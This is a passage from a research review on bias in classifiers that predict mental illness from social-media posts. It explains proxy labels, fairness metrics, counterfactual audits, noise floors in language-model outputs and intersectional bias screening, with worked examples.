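| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The classifier that scored best on its own data did worst on the patients, with an AUC of 0.20. This is far below chance: given one ill and one healthy person, it usually rated the healthy person as more likely to be ill. Checks by psychiatrists improved the result, but only to chance. Labeling all 29 people as ill would have been 69% accurate, while none of the three proxy-trained classifiers exceeded 55%.

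In the classifier trained on followers, the strongest signs of schizophrenia included "mental health", "help", "illness", "thanks" and "stigma", words people use when they campaign, care for a relative or work in the field. The classifier flagged a healthy volunteer who had joked about using a phone in day mode "because I am mentally ill", and it missed a patient who swore a lot, because swearing counted as a sign of health. The classifier trained on checked disclosures missed a patient who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies. Ernala and colleagues conclude that the proxy-trained classifiers recognised people who were opening up about schizophrenia or looking for support, which the patients in their sample did not do online.

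The test is small, and each healthy volunteer shifts the false positive rate by 11 percentage points. It also changed the platform along with the labels. The proxy-trained classifiers had learned from Twitter, whereas 99% of the posts in the patient study came from Facebook, so the fourth classifier had an advantage unrelated to the quality of its labels. Ernala and colleagues argued that the language on the two sites was equivalent because the average word representations were very similar (0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy volunteers, where 1 is identical). But on a comparable measure, the followers' posts had a similarity of 0.91 to the patients' posts, and the researchers thought this gap helped explain the failure.

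So it is impossible to tell how much of the collapse came from the labels and how much from the change of site. The ranking of the three proxies is more informative, since all three faced the same change. The classifier with psychiatrist-checked labels did best despite having the least training data, and the followers' classifier did worst despite having the most.

### Who discloses and who stays silent

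People who publicly announce a diagnosis are unlikely to be typical of people who have one. Most of the patients in Ernala and colleagues' study kept their accounts private, so a search of public posts would have missed them. Harrigian and Dredze noticed that the depressed users in their Twitter dataset tended to overshare, often posting about sex, family conflict and drugs. Yet clinical research they cite finds that people with depression usually reveal less about their emotions than others do. A classifier trained on such data may partly be detecting a willingness to discuss taboo subjects.

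People who have a condition but don't disclose it also distort the data, because some of them end up as controls. Harrigian and Dredze had an annotator read tweets from 83 control users, and 3 of them showed strong evidence of depression while another 12 showed some evidence. The classifier then learns to treat these people's way of writing as healthy.

Self-disclosed diagnoses can bias a classifier between groups if one group discloses less than another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men are depressed, but that 30 of the women and only 10 of the men have said so online. Pattern matching for these disclosures will find three times as many depressed women as depressed men, and a classifier trained on those labels will learn that women are more likely to be depressed. It will also have few examples of how depressed men write. Such a difference is plausible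 because men seek help less often, and someone who has never seen a doctor has no diagnosis to disclose. Harrigian and Dredze similarly warn that estimates based on people who disclose can overlook communities with conservative attitudes to mental health.

People who disclose a mental illness may also disclose more about their identity. *Fusing Visual, Textual and Connectivity Clues for Studying Mental Health* (Yazdavar, Mahdavinejad and colleagues, 2019) compared 3,981 Twitter users whom human judges had marked as likely to be depressed with 4,789 controls. In the depressed group, 20.6% gave their age in their profile, against 5% of the controls, and 23% gave their gender, against 12%. At these rates, stating an age would multiply the odds of depression by about four, whatever the age was. A classifier could thus learn to treat "I'm 17" or "I'm a woman" as a sign of illness even if being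 17 or a woman had no link to the illness.

Part of this difference arises because the researchers found the depressed users by searching profile descriptions for terms associated with depression. Someone who writes "anxiety, self-harm" in a profile is already sharing personal information there, and is more likely to include an age too. The result is therefore weak evidence that depressed people in general disclose more, but much better evidence about the training data, because any dataset that identifies ill users by their profiles will contain the same association between depression and disclosure. Openness also depended on the type of information, since 4% of the depressed users showed their face in a profile picture, compared with 12% of the controls.

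Stricter rules for choosing disclosures produce cleaner labels but a narrower sample. In *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 83,140 Reddit users who might have disclosed a diagnosis in 2024 and ended with 739. One late step excluded 977 of 1,881 people because their disclosure named more than one of the study's eight conditions. Multiple diagnoses are common (27% of diagnosed users in the SMHD dataset reported more than one), so the people who remain have unusually simple histories. More than half of the final sample had disclosed ADHD.

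### How long a diagnosis stays true

Depression often comes in episodes, but a label based on a disclosure usually stays fixed. Harrigian and Dredze tested how this affects the data by collecting newer tweets from people in the 2015 dataset. For each person and three-year period, an annotator read up to 30 of the tweets that had most raised the classifier's estimate of depression and judged whether they contained evidence of the illness.

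In 2012–2015, around the time of the disclosures, 76% of the depressed group showed at least some evidence of depression. This fell to 45% in 2015–2018 and 39% in 2018–2021. Training a classifier on the newest tweets with the original labels would teach it that many posts with no visible sign of depression are examples of it.

These percentages are rough. Thirty tweets are a small part of what someone writes in three years, and people may stop tweeting about an illness they still have. Automatically counting any mention of having a depression diagnosis as strong evidence creates an error in the other direction. The annotator marked only 13 cases in the depressed group as in remission, 10 of them from the original period, and other annotators often disagreed about which cases were in remission.

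The classifiers' AUC within each period changed surprisingly little, from 0.71 to 0.66 to 0.68. If the classifiers had mainly been detecting depression, halving the visible evidence should have lowered the AUC more. Harrigian and Dredze suspect that the classifiers were relying on stable traits of the people who disclose, such as an irritable tone or a habit of oversharing.

The pattern is different over shorter periods. Ma and colleagues removed each person's disclosure and searched their other posts, from a year before it to a year after, for phrases describing difficulties typical of the condition. For six of the eight conditions, the last month before disclosure had more of this language than any earlier month. The language did not fade afterwards, and for four conditions it peaked after the disclosure. The researchers found no statistically significant change for any condition between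 the same people's posts in the month before disclosure and the month after. A disclosure therefore seems to be a poor marker of when an illness starts or ends.

Explicit symptom language was also rare. Ma and colleagues divided the difficulties of depression into five types, such as low mood and self-devaluation. Even in the peak month before disclosure, the average post by someone with depression matched under 3% of these types. The true figure is higher, because the phrase lists used for matching missed more than half of the difficulties that human readers found. Even so, a label that covers all of a person's posts will cover many that show no symptoms. As disclosure approached, the search for a clinical explanation (talk of diagnoses, therapy, medication and symptom labels) grew more than any other theme in five of the eight conditions. Classifiers trained on people who disclose may learn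 what Ma and colleagues call "patterns of platform visibility" instead of the condition itself.

### When the disclosure is in the text being scored

How a classifier responds to a disclosure depends partly on how its developers cleaned the training data. SMHD doesn't contain the word "depression", so a simple word-based classifier trained on it will ignore the word in a new post. If the developers removed only the original disclosure, as in eRisk2017, many other mentions of diagnosis and treatment remain, and the classifier can learn to treat them as signs of illness. A pretrained neural network may respond to these words with either cleaning method, because they appeared in its pretraining data.

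Zhang and colleagues' system is designed to respond to disclosures. It compares each post with a set of template sentences and uses the similarity of the closest match as the post's risk score. Most templates describe symptoms, such as "I always cry", but the set also includes "I am diagnosed with depression" and "I am treating my depression". The highest-scoring posts go to the classifier that makes the final prediction. Someone who writes "I was diagnosed with depression in 2015 and I've been well for years" would probably get a high score, since most of the sentence matches a template. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sentence comparison method handles negation poorly.

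The risk score also has little to do with severity. Zhang and colleagues took their symptom templates from the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire with four levels for each symptom. For sadness, these range from not feeling sad to being so sad that one can't stand it. The sentence comparison had difficulty telling such levels apart, so the researchers reduced each symptom to one sentence, such as "I feel sad". This may be acceptable in a system that only detects depression, but anyone who read the score as a measure of severity would be misled, particularly about a person who often mentions a stable, well-treated condition.

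Posts from people supporting others are also difficult to classify. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the heavily weighted citalopram post began by sympathising with another user whose medication had not worked. People who give support in suicide forums often know the subject from experience, and their posts contain the same words as posts from people in danger.

Gaur, Alambo and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge-aware Assessment of Severity of Suicide Risk for Early Intervention*, tried to separate the two. Four psychiatrists labelled 500 Reddit users with a scheme based on the Columbia scale. To the scale's categories of suicidal thoughts, behaviour and attempts, the scheme added a "supportive" class for people with no sign of past or present risk and an "indicator" class for people who use the language of risk without being suicidal themselves. It has no obvious place for someone who survived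 an attempt ten years ago and now writes to comfort a stranger. The attempt raises that person's long-term risk, but a classifier that puts them in the same class as someone who made an attempt last night treats a past attempt as current danger. Patil and colleagues' prompt could lead to the same error because it sets no time limit on past attempts.

Naming a mental illness can by itself shift a toxicity classifier's score. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, inserted phrases for various disabilities into otherwise identical sentences and found that mentions of mental illness raised the toxicity score. They also found that comments about mental illness in a public dataset for training such classifiers mentioned gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction unusually often. The word "gay" got its high toxicity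 score through the same mechanism. A depression classifier could learn a comparable association from support forums, although the size of the effect on toxicity scores doesn't indicate how large the effect on predicted severity would be.

None of the studies described here measured that second effect. A study would need to add "I was diagnosed with depression" to a post, leave the described symptoms unchanged, and record how much the predicted severity changes. A past diagnosis does raise the chance that someone is ill now, so the added sentence could justify a somewhat higher probability of depression, but not a higher PHQ-9 estimate for the same two weeks of symptoms.

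### When every possible answer is an illness

A classifier can also label people who have disclosed nothing. *Mental Health Self-Disclosure on Social Media throughout the Pandemic Period* (Husnic, Cobeli and Yadav, 2025) applied a version of MentalRoBERTa to 111,317 comments written between March and July 2020 on r/unitedkingdom, a general forum. The model had seven labels: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder, schizophrenia, autism and "mental health". None was for comments that showed no condition.

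Such a model computes a score for each label and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Husnic and colleagues then assigned each comment the label with the largest share. If a comment about train fares gives the model no useful evidence, each label might get about 14%, and one with 15% would be assigned. Every comment in the forum therefore received a mental-health label, most often depression. The model's reported accuracy of 81% does not show how it handles comments that fit none of the labels.

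Husnic and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend adding a label for ordinary posts. But they also interpret the results as changes in the public's mental health, reporting that "schizophrenia levels" spiked when the first restrictions were lifted and that depression fell in the week when shops reopened. They found no significant difference in the daily proportions of the labels, so the number of labelled comments mostly rose and fell with the total number of comments.

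## How is the bias measured?

Researchers look for unintended bias in two ways. They run a classifier on posts by real people and compare its errors across groups, or they change the identity stated in a post and check whether the prediction changes. Group comparisons show how the classifier treats actual writers, but they require reliable labels and knowledge of each writer's group. Altering posts requires neither, because each post is compared with its own edited version, but it shows only the effect of the edited words.

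### Comparing groups of real writers

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined two of the most common criteria. Let Y be the writer's true state (1 for ill, 0 for well), Ŷ the prediction (1 for flagged) and G the writer's group. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

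Equalized odds requires this and the same false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Under equalized odds, a classifier may flag one group at a higher rate only if that group has a higher rate of illness. Hardt and colleagues rejected a simpler criterion, demographic parity, which requires the classifier to flag the same proportion of every group. A perfect classifier would fail demographic parity whenever the groups have different rates of illness.

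Hardt and colleagues explained equal opportunity with loans, where people want the positive prediction and the main concern is that those who would repay can get one. If a depression flag brings a police visit, false positives matter at least as much as true positives, so equal true positive rates are not enough.

Calibration concerns the meaning of a score. If S is the predicted risk, then for every value s:

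P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

Calibration within groups requires that, among people with a score of 0.3, 30% are ill in each group. Predictive parity is the equivalent for yes-or-no predictions, and requires the share of flags that are correct to be the same in every group.

### Why the criteria conflict

In an invented example, a classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

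| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 100 | 300 |
| Well people | 900 | 700 |
| Ill people flagged (80%) | 80 | 240 |
| Well people flagged (10%) | 90 | 70 |
| Correct flags | 80 of 170 (47%) | 240 of 310 (77%) |

The classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly, yet more than half of its flags in group A are wrong, compared with fewer than a quarter in group B. This happens because group A has more healthy people to flag by mistake and fewer ill people to flag correctly.

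Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how these quantities depend on each other. If p is the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are correct, then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate, only p/(1 − p) can differ on the right-hand side. It is 1/9 in group A and 3/7 in group B, so the false positive rates must differ too. The classifier would need a false positive rate of 2.6% in group A for 77% of its flags there to be correct while still catching 80% of the group's ill members. Lowering group B's PPV to 47% instead would mean wrongly flagging 270 of its well members, up from 70.

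Scores have the same problem, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved. They considered calibration along with two conditions that resemble equalized odds: ill people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should well people. Call these averages y for ill people and x for well people. In a calibrated group the overall average score equals the base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to:

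x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

Groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same base rate, unless prediction is perfect, with x equal to 0 and y equal to 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a classifier can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

These results came out of a dispute about COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones were recorded as reoffending. Base rates also differ in mental health. If sexual minorities are about three times as likely to report suicidality, as the meta-analysis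 cited earlier found, no imperfect classifier of suicidality can meet every criterion for both them and other writers.

*Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that equal opportunity and predictive parity can both hold despite unequal base rates, provided that the false positive rates differ. In the example, this is the option with a false positive rate of 2.6% in group A. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing a criterion to suit the use. For screening that leads to a second look, equal rates of missed cases may matter most. False positives matter most for detention, and calibration matters most for a score that a physician reads against one threshold. By that reasoning, a chatbot that shows a helpline number should have equal true positive rates across groups, while a system that triggers welfare checks should have equal false positive rates.

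### Measures that do not depend on a threshold

A classifier can satisfy equalized odds at one threshold and violate it at another. Borkan and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by using AUC, the chance that a random ill person scores higher than a random well one. They divide the test data into one identity group and everyone else (the "background"), and then compute three AUCs from different combinations of ill and well people:

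| Measure | Ill people from | Well people from | What a low value reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | The classifier cannot tell ill from well members |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) | the background | the group | Well members score too high: false positives |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) | the group | the background | Ill members score too low: false negatives |

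Suppose three ill people in the background score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and three well members of the group score 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85. The ill person scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 0.67. Any threshold low enough to catch all three ill people also flags at least two of the three well members.

If a classifier added the same amount to every gay writer's severity score, the subgroup AUC would not detect it, because the order of scores within the group would stay the same. A developer who checked only the subgroup AUC would therefore miss the kind of bias that an identity term is most likely to cause.

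If the added amount is small, all three AUCs can be a perfect 1.0. Borkan and colleagues therefore also define an average equality gap, which compares ill people with ill people:

gap = 1/2 − P(a random ill person in the background scores above a random ill member of the group)

One measure of bias compares the scores of ill people in a group with those of ill people outside it. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means that the group's members score higher. A second measure makes the same comparison among well people. Small shifts may not matter to a system that only flags people, but they do matter if a clinician reads the score as a measure of severity.

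Borkan and colleagues grouped comments by the identities mentioned in them, but testing how a mental-health classifier treats gay people requires knowing which writers are gay.

Errors in the labels also affect all these measures. Suppose that 100 of the 300 ill people in group B had never disclosed a diagnosis and were therefore labelled healthy. The classifier correctly flags 80 of them, along with 70 people who are healthy, so its measured false positive rate is 150 of 800, or 19%, although the true rate is 10%. It appears biased against group B because it detects illness that the labels miss. A classifier that had learned to overlook the same people as the labels would look fair.

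### Changing only the stated identity

Toxicity research offers a simple example of a counterfactual pair. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tested a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Their criterion, counterfactual token fairness, limits how far a swap may move the score. If f(x) is the score for a text x and x′ is the same text with a different identity term, then for every such pair:

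|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference the tester will accept. The average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all pairs is the counterfactual token fairness gap. On harmless comments from a real forum it was 0.14, so swapping one identity term for another changed the toxicity score by 14 percentage points on average.

The gap ignores whether a score rises or falls. For predictions of severity, two other measures are easier to interpret:

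flip rate = number of pairs with different predictions ÷ number of pairs

signed severity shift = sum of (severity after the edit − severity before) ÷ number of pairs

Suppose a researcher adds "I'm an immigrant" to 100 posts, and the predicted severity rises by one level in 15, falls by one level in 5 and stays the same in 80. The flip rate, or share of predictions that change, is 20%. The signed shift, or average change, is (15 − 5)/100, or +0.10 levels. If 10 posts had gone up and 10 down, the flip rate would still be 20% but the shift would be zero. Opposite effects can cancel out in this way if, for instance, the classifier rates young immigrants as more severely ill and older ones as less so. An audit should report both numbers.

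A classifier can do well on altered texts and still make more errors on real posts from one group than from others. Suppose immigrants often write about visa hearings, and a classifier has never learned to recognise depression in such posts. It could ignore the word "immigrant", with a flip rate of zero, and still miss a larger share of depressed immigrants than of other depressed writers. Conversely, a classifier can predict correctly in the contexts where each identity term normally appears, but change its prediction when someone swaps in a different term. Garg and colleagues conclude that a classifier may meet one kind of criterion while completely failing the other.

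Some pairs of sentences that differ only in an identity term should not get the same prediction. Garg and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals and give the example of "That's so gay", which is a common insult, and "That's so straight", which is not. In a mental-health post, "my parents threw me out because I'm gay" describes a familiar form of rejection, but with "straight" it is so odd that a reader might suspect a joke or a delusion. Deciding which pairs should get the same prediction requires a judgement about the task that no formula can supply.

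### What severity adds

On an ordered scale, rating a severe case as mild is worse than rating it as moderately severe, and rating severity too low has different consequences from rating it too high. Emergency medicine calls these errors undertriage and overtriage. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, measured both in ten open models. The models assigned sick children to levels of the Emergency Severity Index, where 1 is the most urgent and 5 the least. The researchers added one fact to each case, such as the family's insurance status or need for an interpreter. If Δ is the new level minus the old one, then:

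undertriage shift = P(Δ > 0)

overtriage shift = P(Δ < 0)

significant shift = P(|Δ| > 1)

The PHQ-9 runs in the opposite direction, so undertriage would be a negative change there.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, changed its level in 16% of the tests. Its average absolute change across all tests was 0.171 levels, or about 1.07 levels per change, so nearly all the changes were of a single level. After the researchers trained the model further on triage cases, these figures fell to 5.3% and 0.053. Larger and medically trained models were not consistently more stable. The prompt told every model to ignore insurance, language and the other added facts.

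*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, divides the number of cases in which a model rates the female version as less urgent by the number in which it rates the male version as less urgent. A ratio of 1 means no preference for either. The audit compares models with human raters using quadratic-weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that weights each error by the square of its size, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. But squaring discards the direction of the error, so kappa alone cannot show whether a model underrates a group.

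The measured bias in PHQ-9 predictions also depends on whether an audit counts points or severity levels. A rise from 9 to 10 moves a person from mild to moderate depression and reaches the usual threshold, while a rise from 5 to 9 stays within the mild range and below the threshold. A small average bias in points can still affect many decisions if many people score close to a cut point.

A further complication is that the questionnaire behind the label may not work the same way in every group. For a fair comparison, people who are equally ill should have the same chance of giving each set of answers, whichever group they belong to:

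P(answers | true severity, group) = P(answers | true severity)

Measuring a classifier's bias against questionnaire scores assumes that equally depressed people score the same on average whatever their group, a property statisticians call measurement invariance. The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire includes tiredness, poor sleep and changes in appetite, so a group with more night-shift workers could score higher at the same level of depression. Stigma could have the opposite effect. If members of one group tend to mark low mood a point lower than equally depressed people in other groups, someone who would otherwise score 10 scores 9 and is classed as not depressed. A classifier that judges that person's post correctly would then seem to overrate the group's severity. Comparing the classifier's predictions with total questionnaire scores can't reveal this problem. Researchers would have to compare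 answers to each item among similarly ill people from different groups, or check the questionnaire against an independent interview.

Counterfactual measures avoid this difficulty because they compare a model's predictions only with one another. For the same reason, they cannot show which of two differing predictions is correct.

### How often a prediction changes by itself

A conventional classifier normally returns the same score for the same text. Large language models usually generate text partly at random, so they may give different answers to the same prompt. A flip rate of 20% therefore means little without the noise floor, which is the rate at which answers flip when the prompt hasn't changed.

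In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical language-model agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases and compared every pair of runs. The agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A prompt that asks for "severity" without defining the levels may well produce a rate near the upper end of that range.

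Bellibatlu and colleagues also worked out how a real effect shows up in the flip rate. For a yes-or-no decision on a single case:

expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + (change in the probability of "yes")²

Suppose a model flags a certain post 40% of the time and an added disclosure raises this to 50%. Two runs on the original post differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), and two runs on the altered post differ 50% of the time, so the average floor is 49%. The flip rate between the original and altered posts is 50%. The disclosure therefore produces 10 extra flags per 100 runs but raises the flip rate only one percentage point above the floor, so a flip rate no higher than the floor isn't evidence of fairness.

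The direction of the flips is more informative than their number. Suppose that rerunning the 100 posts unedited changes the predicted severity of 18 of them. The 20 flips after adding "I'm an immigrant" are then barely more than expected. But random changes should go up about as often as down, and 15 of these 20 went up. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a shift. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend such a signed test. It needs only one run per version of each post, while estimating the effect on a single post requires repeated runs.

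Setting a model's "temperature" to zero makes it choose the most likely next word every time. This eliminated disagreement between runs in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computers, but a model hosted by a company still gave different answers across runs. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the floor in the main model. Because the floor depends on such settings, auditors need to measure it on the system as people will use it.

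In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave four open models six cases of acute pain, varying the patient's race (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and sex. Each version either stated race and sex or gave only a name. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a type of drug. The researchers ran every version with five random seeds (numbers that fix the model's random choices) and compared each patient with a White man on the same case and seed. To measure the noise floor, or the variation due to chance, they also recorded how often identical prompts with different seeds produced different answers.

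In one model, Ministral-3, the pain rating changed in 35% of the pairs of identical prompts but in only 5% of the pairs in which the patient's identity changed. The rate was lower for the identity pairs because the two prompts in each pair shared a seed, which removes much of the randomness. A fair comparison requires different seeds within both kinds of pair. With different seeds, the model's decision on strong opioids changed in 18.8% of the identity pairs and 17.1% of the identical pairs when the case stated race and sex.

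Young and Matthews then tested 24 configurations of 17 models and added 50 cases written by clinicians. For 237 of the 238 differences in pain rating on these 50 cases, the entire range of plausible values lay within a quarter of a point of zero. This is a stronger result than finding no statistically significant difference. The evidence on treatment was weaker. The margin had to be about 16 percentage points to cover every difference in how often a model offered opioids, which is large enough to matter to patients.

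In a trial version of the audit, two of the four models copied the patient's own pain rating whenever the case included it, so their output couldn't vary with the patient's identity. The researchers removed the patient's rating before the main test. Posts used to audit a mental-health classifier could cause the same problem if they include a PHQ-9 score or a phrase such as "my severe depression".

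### Unnatural edits and the choice of baseline

An edit meant to change only a person's identity can change other details too. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, placed phrases such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before medical exam questions. If a question didn't give an age in its opening, their program used 45, even when the patient was a newborn. It also added the same phrase to a question about a study's statistics, which had no patient. The models changed 20.3% of their answers, but some of those changes may have occurred because the edited questions were confusing. The researchers describe the method as a stress test, not a clean causal experiment.

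Automatic word swaps carry similar risks. A program that replaces "straight" with "gay" will turn "I can't think straight" into nonsense, and one that swaps racial terms may alter "a black mood", which has nothing to do with race. Garg and colleagues measured their gap only on texts of ten tokens (words or parts of words) or fewer, because swaps in short texts are more likely to make sense. Posts in support forums are usually longer and may contain several clues to the writer's identity, so changing one term can make a post contradict itself.

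The baseline also affects the result. Comparing a text that adds "I'm gay" with one that adds nothing measures the combined effect of the identity and of an extra sentence about oneself. Using "I'm straight" as the baseline removes the difference in length, but few people mention being straight when they ask for help, so that baseline is unusual. Bellibatlu and colleagues' design uses the same number of descriptors, with the same number of words, in every version. It also provides for control versions that replace the identity with a sham attribute or a rare word. If adding "I'm left-handed" raised the predicted severity as much as adding "I'm gay" did, the model would be reacting to disclosure in general.

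Even a natural baseline can mislead if it consists of one example. In the pain audit, the model Gemma 3 seemed to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men when the case gave only a name. Most of this difference came from one of the two names used for White men. The other patients' ratings were on average 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only reference, the model would have appeared to favour seven groups. Studies of mental-health posts can take a similar precaution by using several wordings of each disclosure.

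### Many comparisons

An audit of ten identities and four models on three outcomes involves 120 comparisons. At a 5% significance threshold, even 20 independent tests of an unbiased model have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *EQUITRIAGE* therefore lowers its threshold to 0.25% for its 20 comparisons between models.

Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between patients. At a 5% threshold, about 69 could be significant by chance, and 25 were. None remained significant after a correction for all the comparisons. Six remained significant after a weaker correction within a single configuration, and all six involved a higher pain rating or more frequent offers of opioids for Black patients, the opposite of the disparity found in human care. A researcher who had tested only one of those models might have published such a result as a finding.

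The number of separate cases also limits what an audit can establish. With six cases, each of which can favour one patient or the other, there are 64 possible patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 3.1%. No result from so few cases could survive correction for seven comparisons. Running the model thousands of times on the same cases does not help, because it shows only how the model treats those six. An audit based on a few handwritten posts has the same weakness.

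### Identities in combination

Some audits test whether a model treats people with two marginalised identities worse than one would expect from each identity separately. The usual method flags a combination if its result is further from the reference than the result for either identity alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method produces many false findings.

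In their example, a model rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher than a Hindu man on anxiety, and a Muslim man 4 points higher than a Hindu man on depression. If the two effects simply add up, a Muslim woman gets 3 extra points of anxiety and 4 of depression, which puts her √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the Hindu man. The usual method flags this as intersectional bias because 5 is more than 3 or 4, although being both Muslim and a woman has no effect beyond the two separate ones. The mistake is even easier to make with a single severity score, because any two effects in the same direction add up to more than either one.

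The Additive Intersectional Screen, which Rahul and colleagues propose, compares each combination with the sum of its parts. It fits a regression in which every identity has its own effect and no two identities interact, and then measures how far the average result for each combination lies from the prediction. In the simplest case, where every value of one attribute appears equally often with every value of the other, this distance is:

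δ = ‖average for both identities − average for the first − average for the second + overall average‖

When there are several outcomes, such as anxiety and depression, the bars denote the length of the difference. For the Muslim woman above, δ is 0. If her ratings differed from the sum of the two effects by 1.5 points in any direction, δ would be 1.5. The usual method can miss such an interaction if the two separate effects nearly cancel each other out.

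To test whether δ is larger than chance would produce, the screen keeps the predicted part of every answer and randomly flips the sign of the remainder. This preserves the separate effects but removes any interaction. The screen repeats this 2,000 times and flags only combinations that stand out from the largest values in the artificial data. Using the largest values also accounts for the number of combinations tested.

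Rahul and colleagues tested both methods on 150 artificial datasets, each with 738 combinations and no interactions, so any combination flagged was a false positive. The usual method flagged an average of 66.1 combinations per dataset, and the screen flagged 0.09. When the researchers added real interactions, the screen found 84% of them and the usual method found 32%, even after they had corrected how it estimates chance.

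Thirteen open models then answered questionnaires on personality, anxiety and depression on behalf of 10,000 invented Indian people, who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion. On average, the screen flagged 22 of the 738 combinations per model (3.0%), while the usual method flagged 52 (7.1%). Both methods flagged only about nine of the same combinations. Gender identity combined with sexual orientation produced the largest group of flags in every model.

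The effects on anxiety were small. A typical model scored a queer transgender person 0.28 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than the sum of the two labels' separate effects would predict, so that person could still score higher than a heterosexual man. The reduction weakened or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts. Only about half of all flagged combinations were flagged again in a new sample of invented people.

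For combinations with too few examples, the researchers changed two labels in the same description, first separately and then together. In 12 of the 13 models, this revealed an interaction between caste and class that the main test could not detect.

Rounding questionnaire answers to whole numbers can also make two separate effects look like an interaction. If two identities each raise an answer by 0.3 points, each effect alone rounds to 0, but together they add 0.6, which rounds to 1. On rounded artificial data, the screen produced at least one false flag in 20% of the datasets, and the other published methods did so in at least 73%. The PHQ-9 also uses whole-number answers, so a single flagged combination in an audit of depression severity needs confirmation on new posts.

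## Do the classifiers work equally well for different groups of writers?

Researchers have seldom checked. Bleuze, Fort and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, reviewed 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used a language model to predict from people's writing whether they had a mental illness or how severe it was. Of these, 164 mentioned bias or clinical usefulness, but that count includes any explicit statement on either subject, even a claim to have removed the bias. The studies most often discussed how researchers had collected their data (107 studies). Only 45 discussed how they had defined the outcome they were predicting, and 31 discussed what might happen once someone used the system.

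Solans Noguero, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa on Social Media* that none of the 52 older papers in Straw and Callison-Burch's review broke down its results by demographic group. One reason is that most datasets of public posts do not record the writer's race or gender, so anyone who wants to compare groups has to guess who belongs to which, or recruit people and ask them. Some studies don't even name the language of their texts. In Bleuze and colleagues' review, this was true of 75 of the 153 studies that used English texts.

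### Race and gender in two Twitter datasets

*Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) seems to be the first study to compare how well depression classifiers work for different groups of writers. It used two Twitter datasets built from self-disclosed diagnoses. CLPsych has 475 users who had stated a diagnosis of depression and 475 controls, and Multitask has 1,400 of each, including some of the same people. Aguirre and colleagues used programs to guess each person's race and gender from the words in their tweets, and kept only people for whom the confidence score was above 95%.

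To find out which groups were under-represented, Aguirre and colleagues combined the demographics of US Twitter users with depression rates from two national surveys. White users and women were over-represented in both datasets, while Hispanic users were the most under-represented. The training portion of CLPsych contained no Hispanic men. The minority groups were so small that the researchers pooled Asian, Black and Hispanic users as "people of color" for the rest of the analysis.

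They then trained a logistic regression on each dataset, using word frequencies, word embeddings, topics and dictionaries of emotional vocabulary. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct (precision) with the share of ill people whom the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate ÷ (precision + true positive rate)

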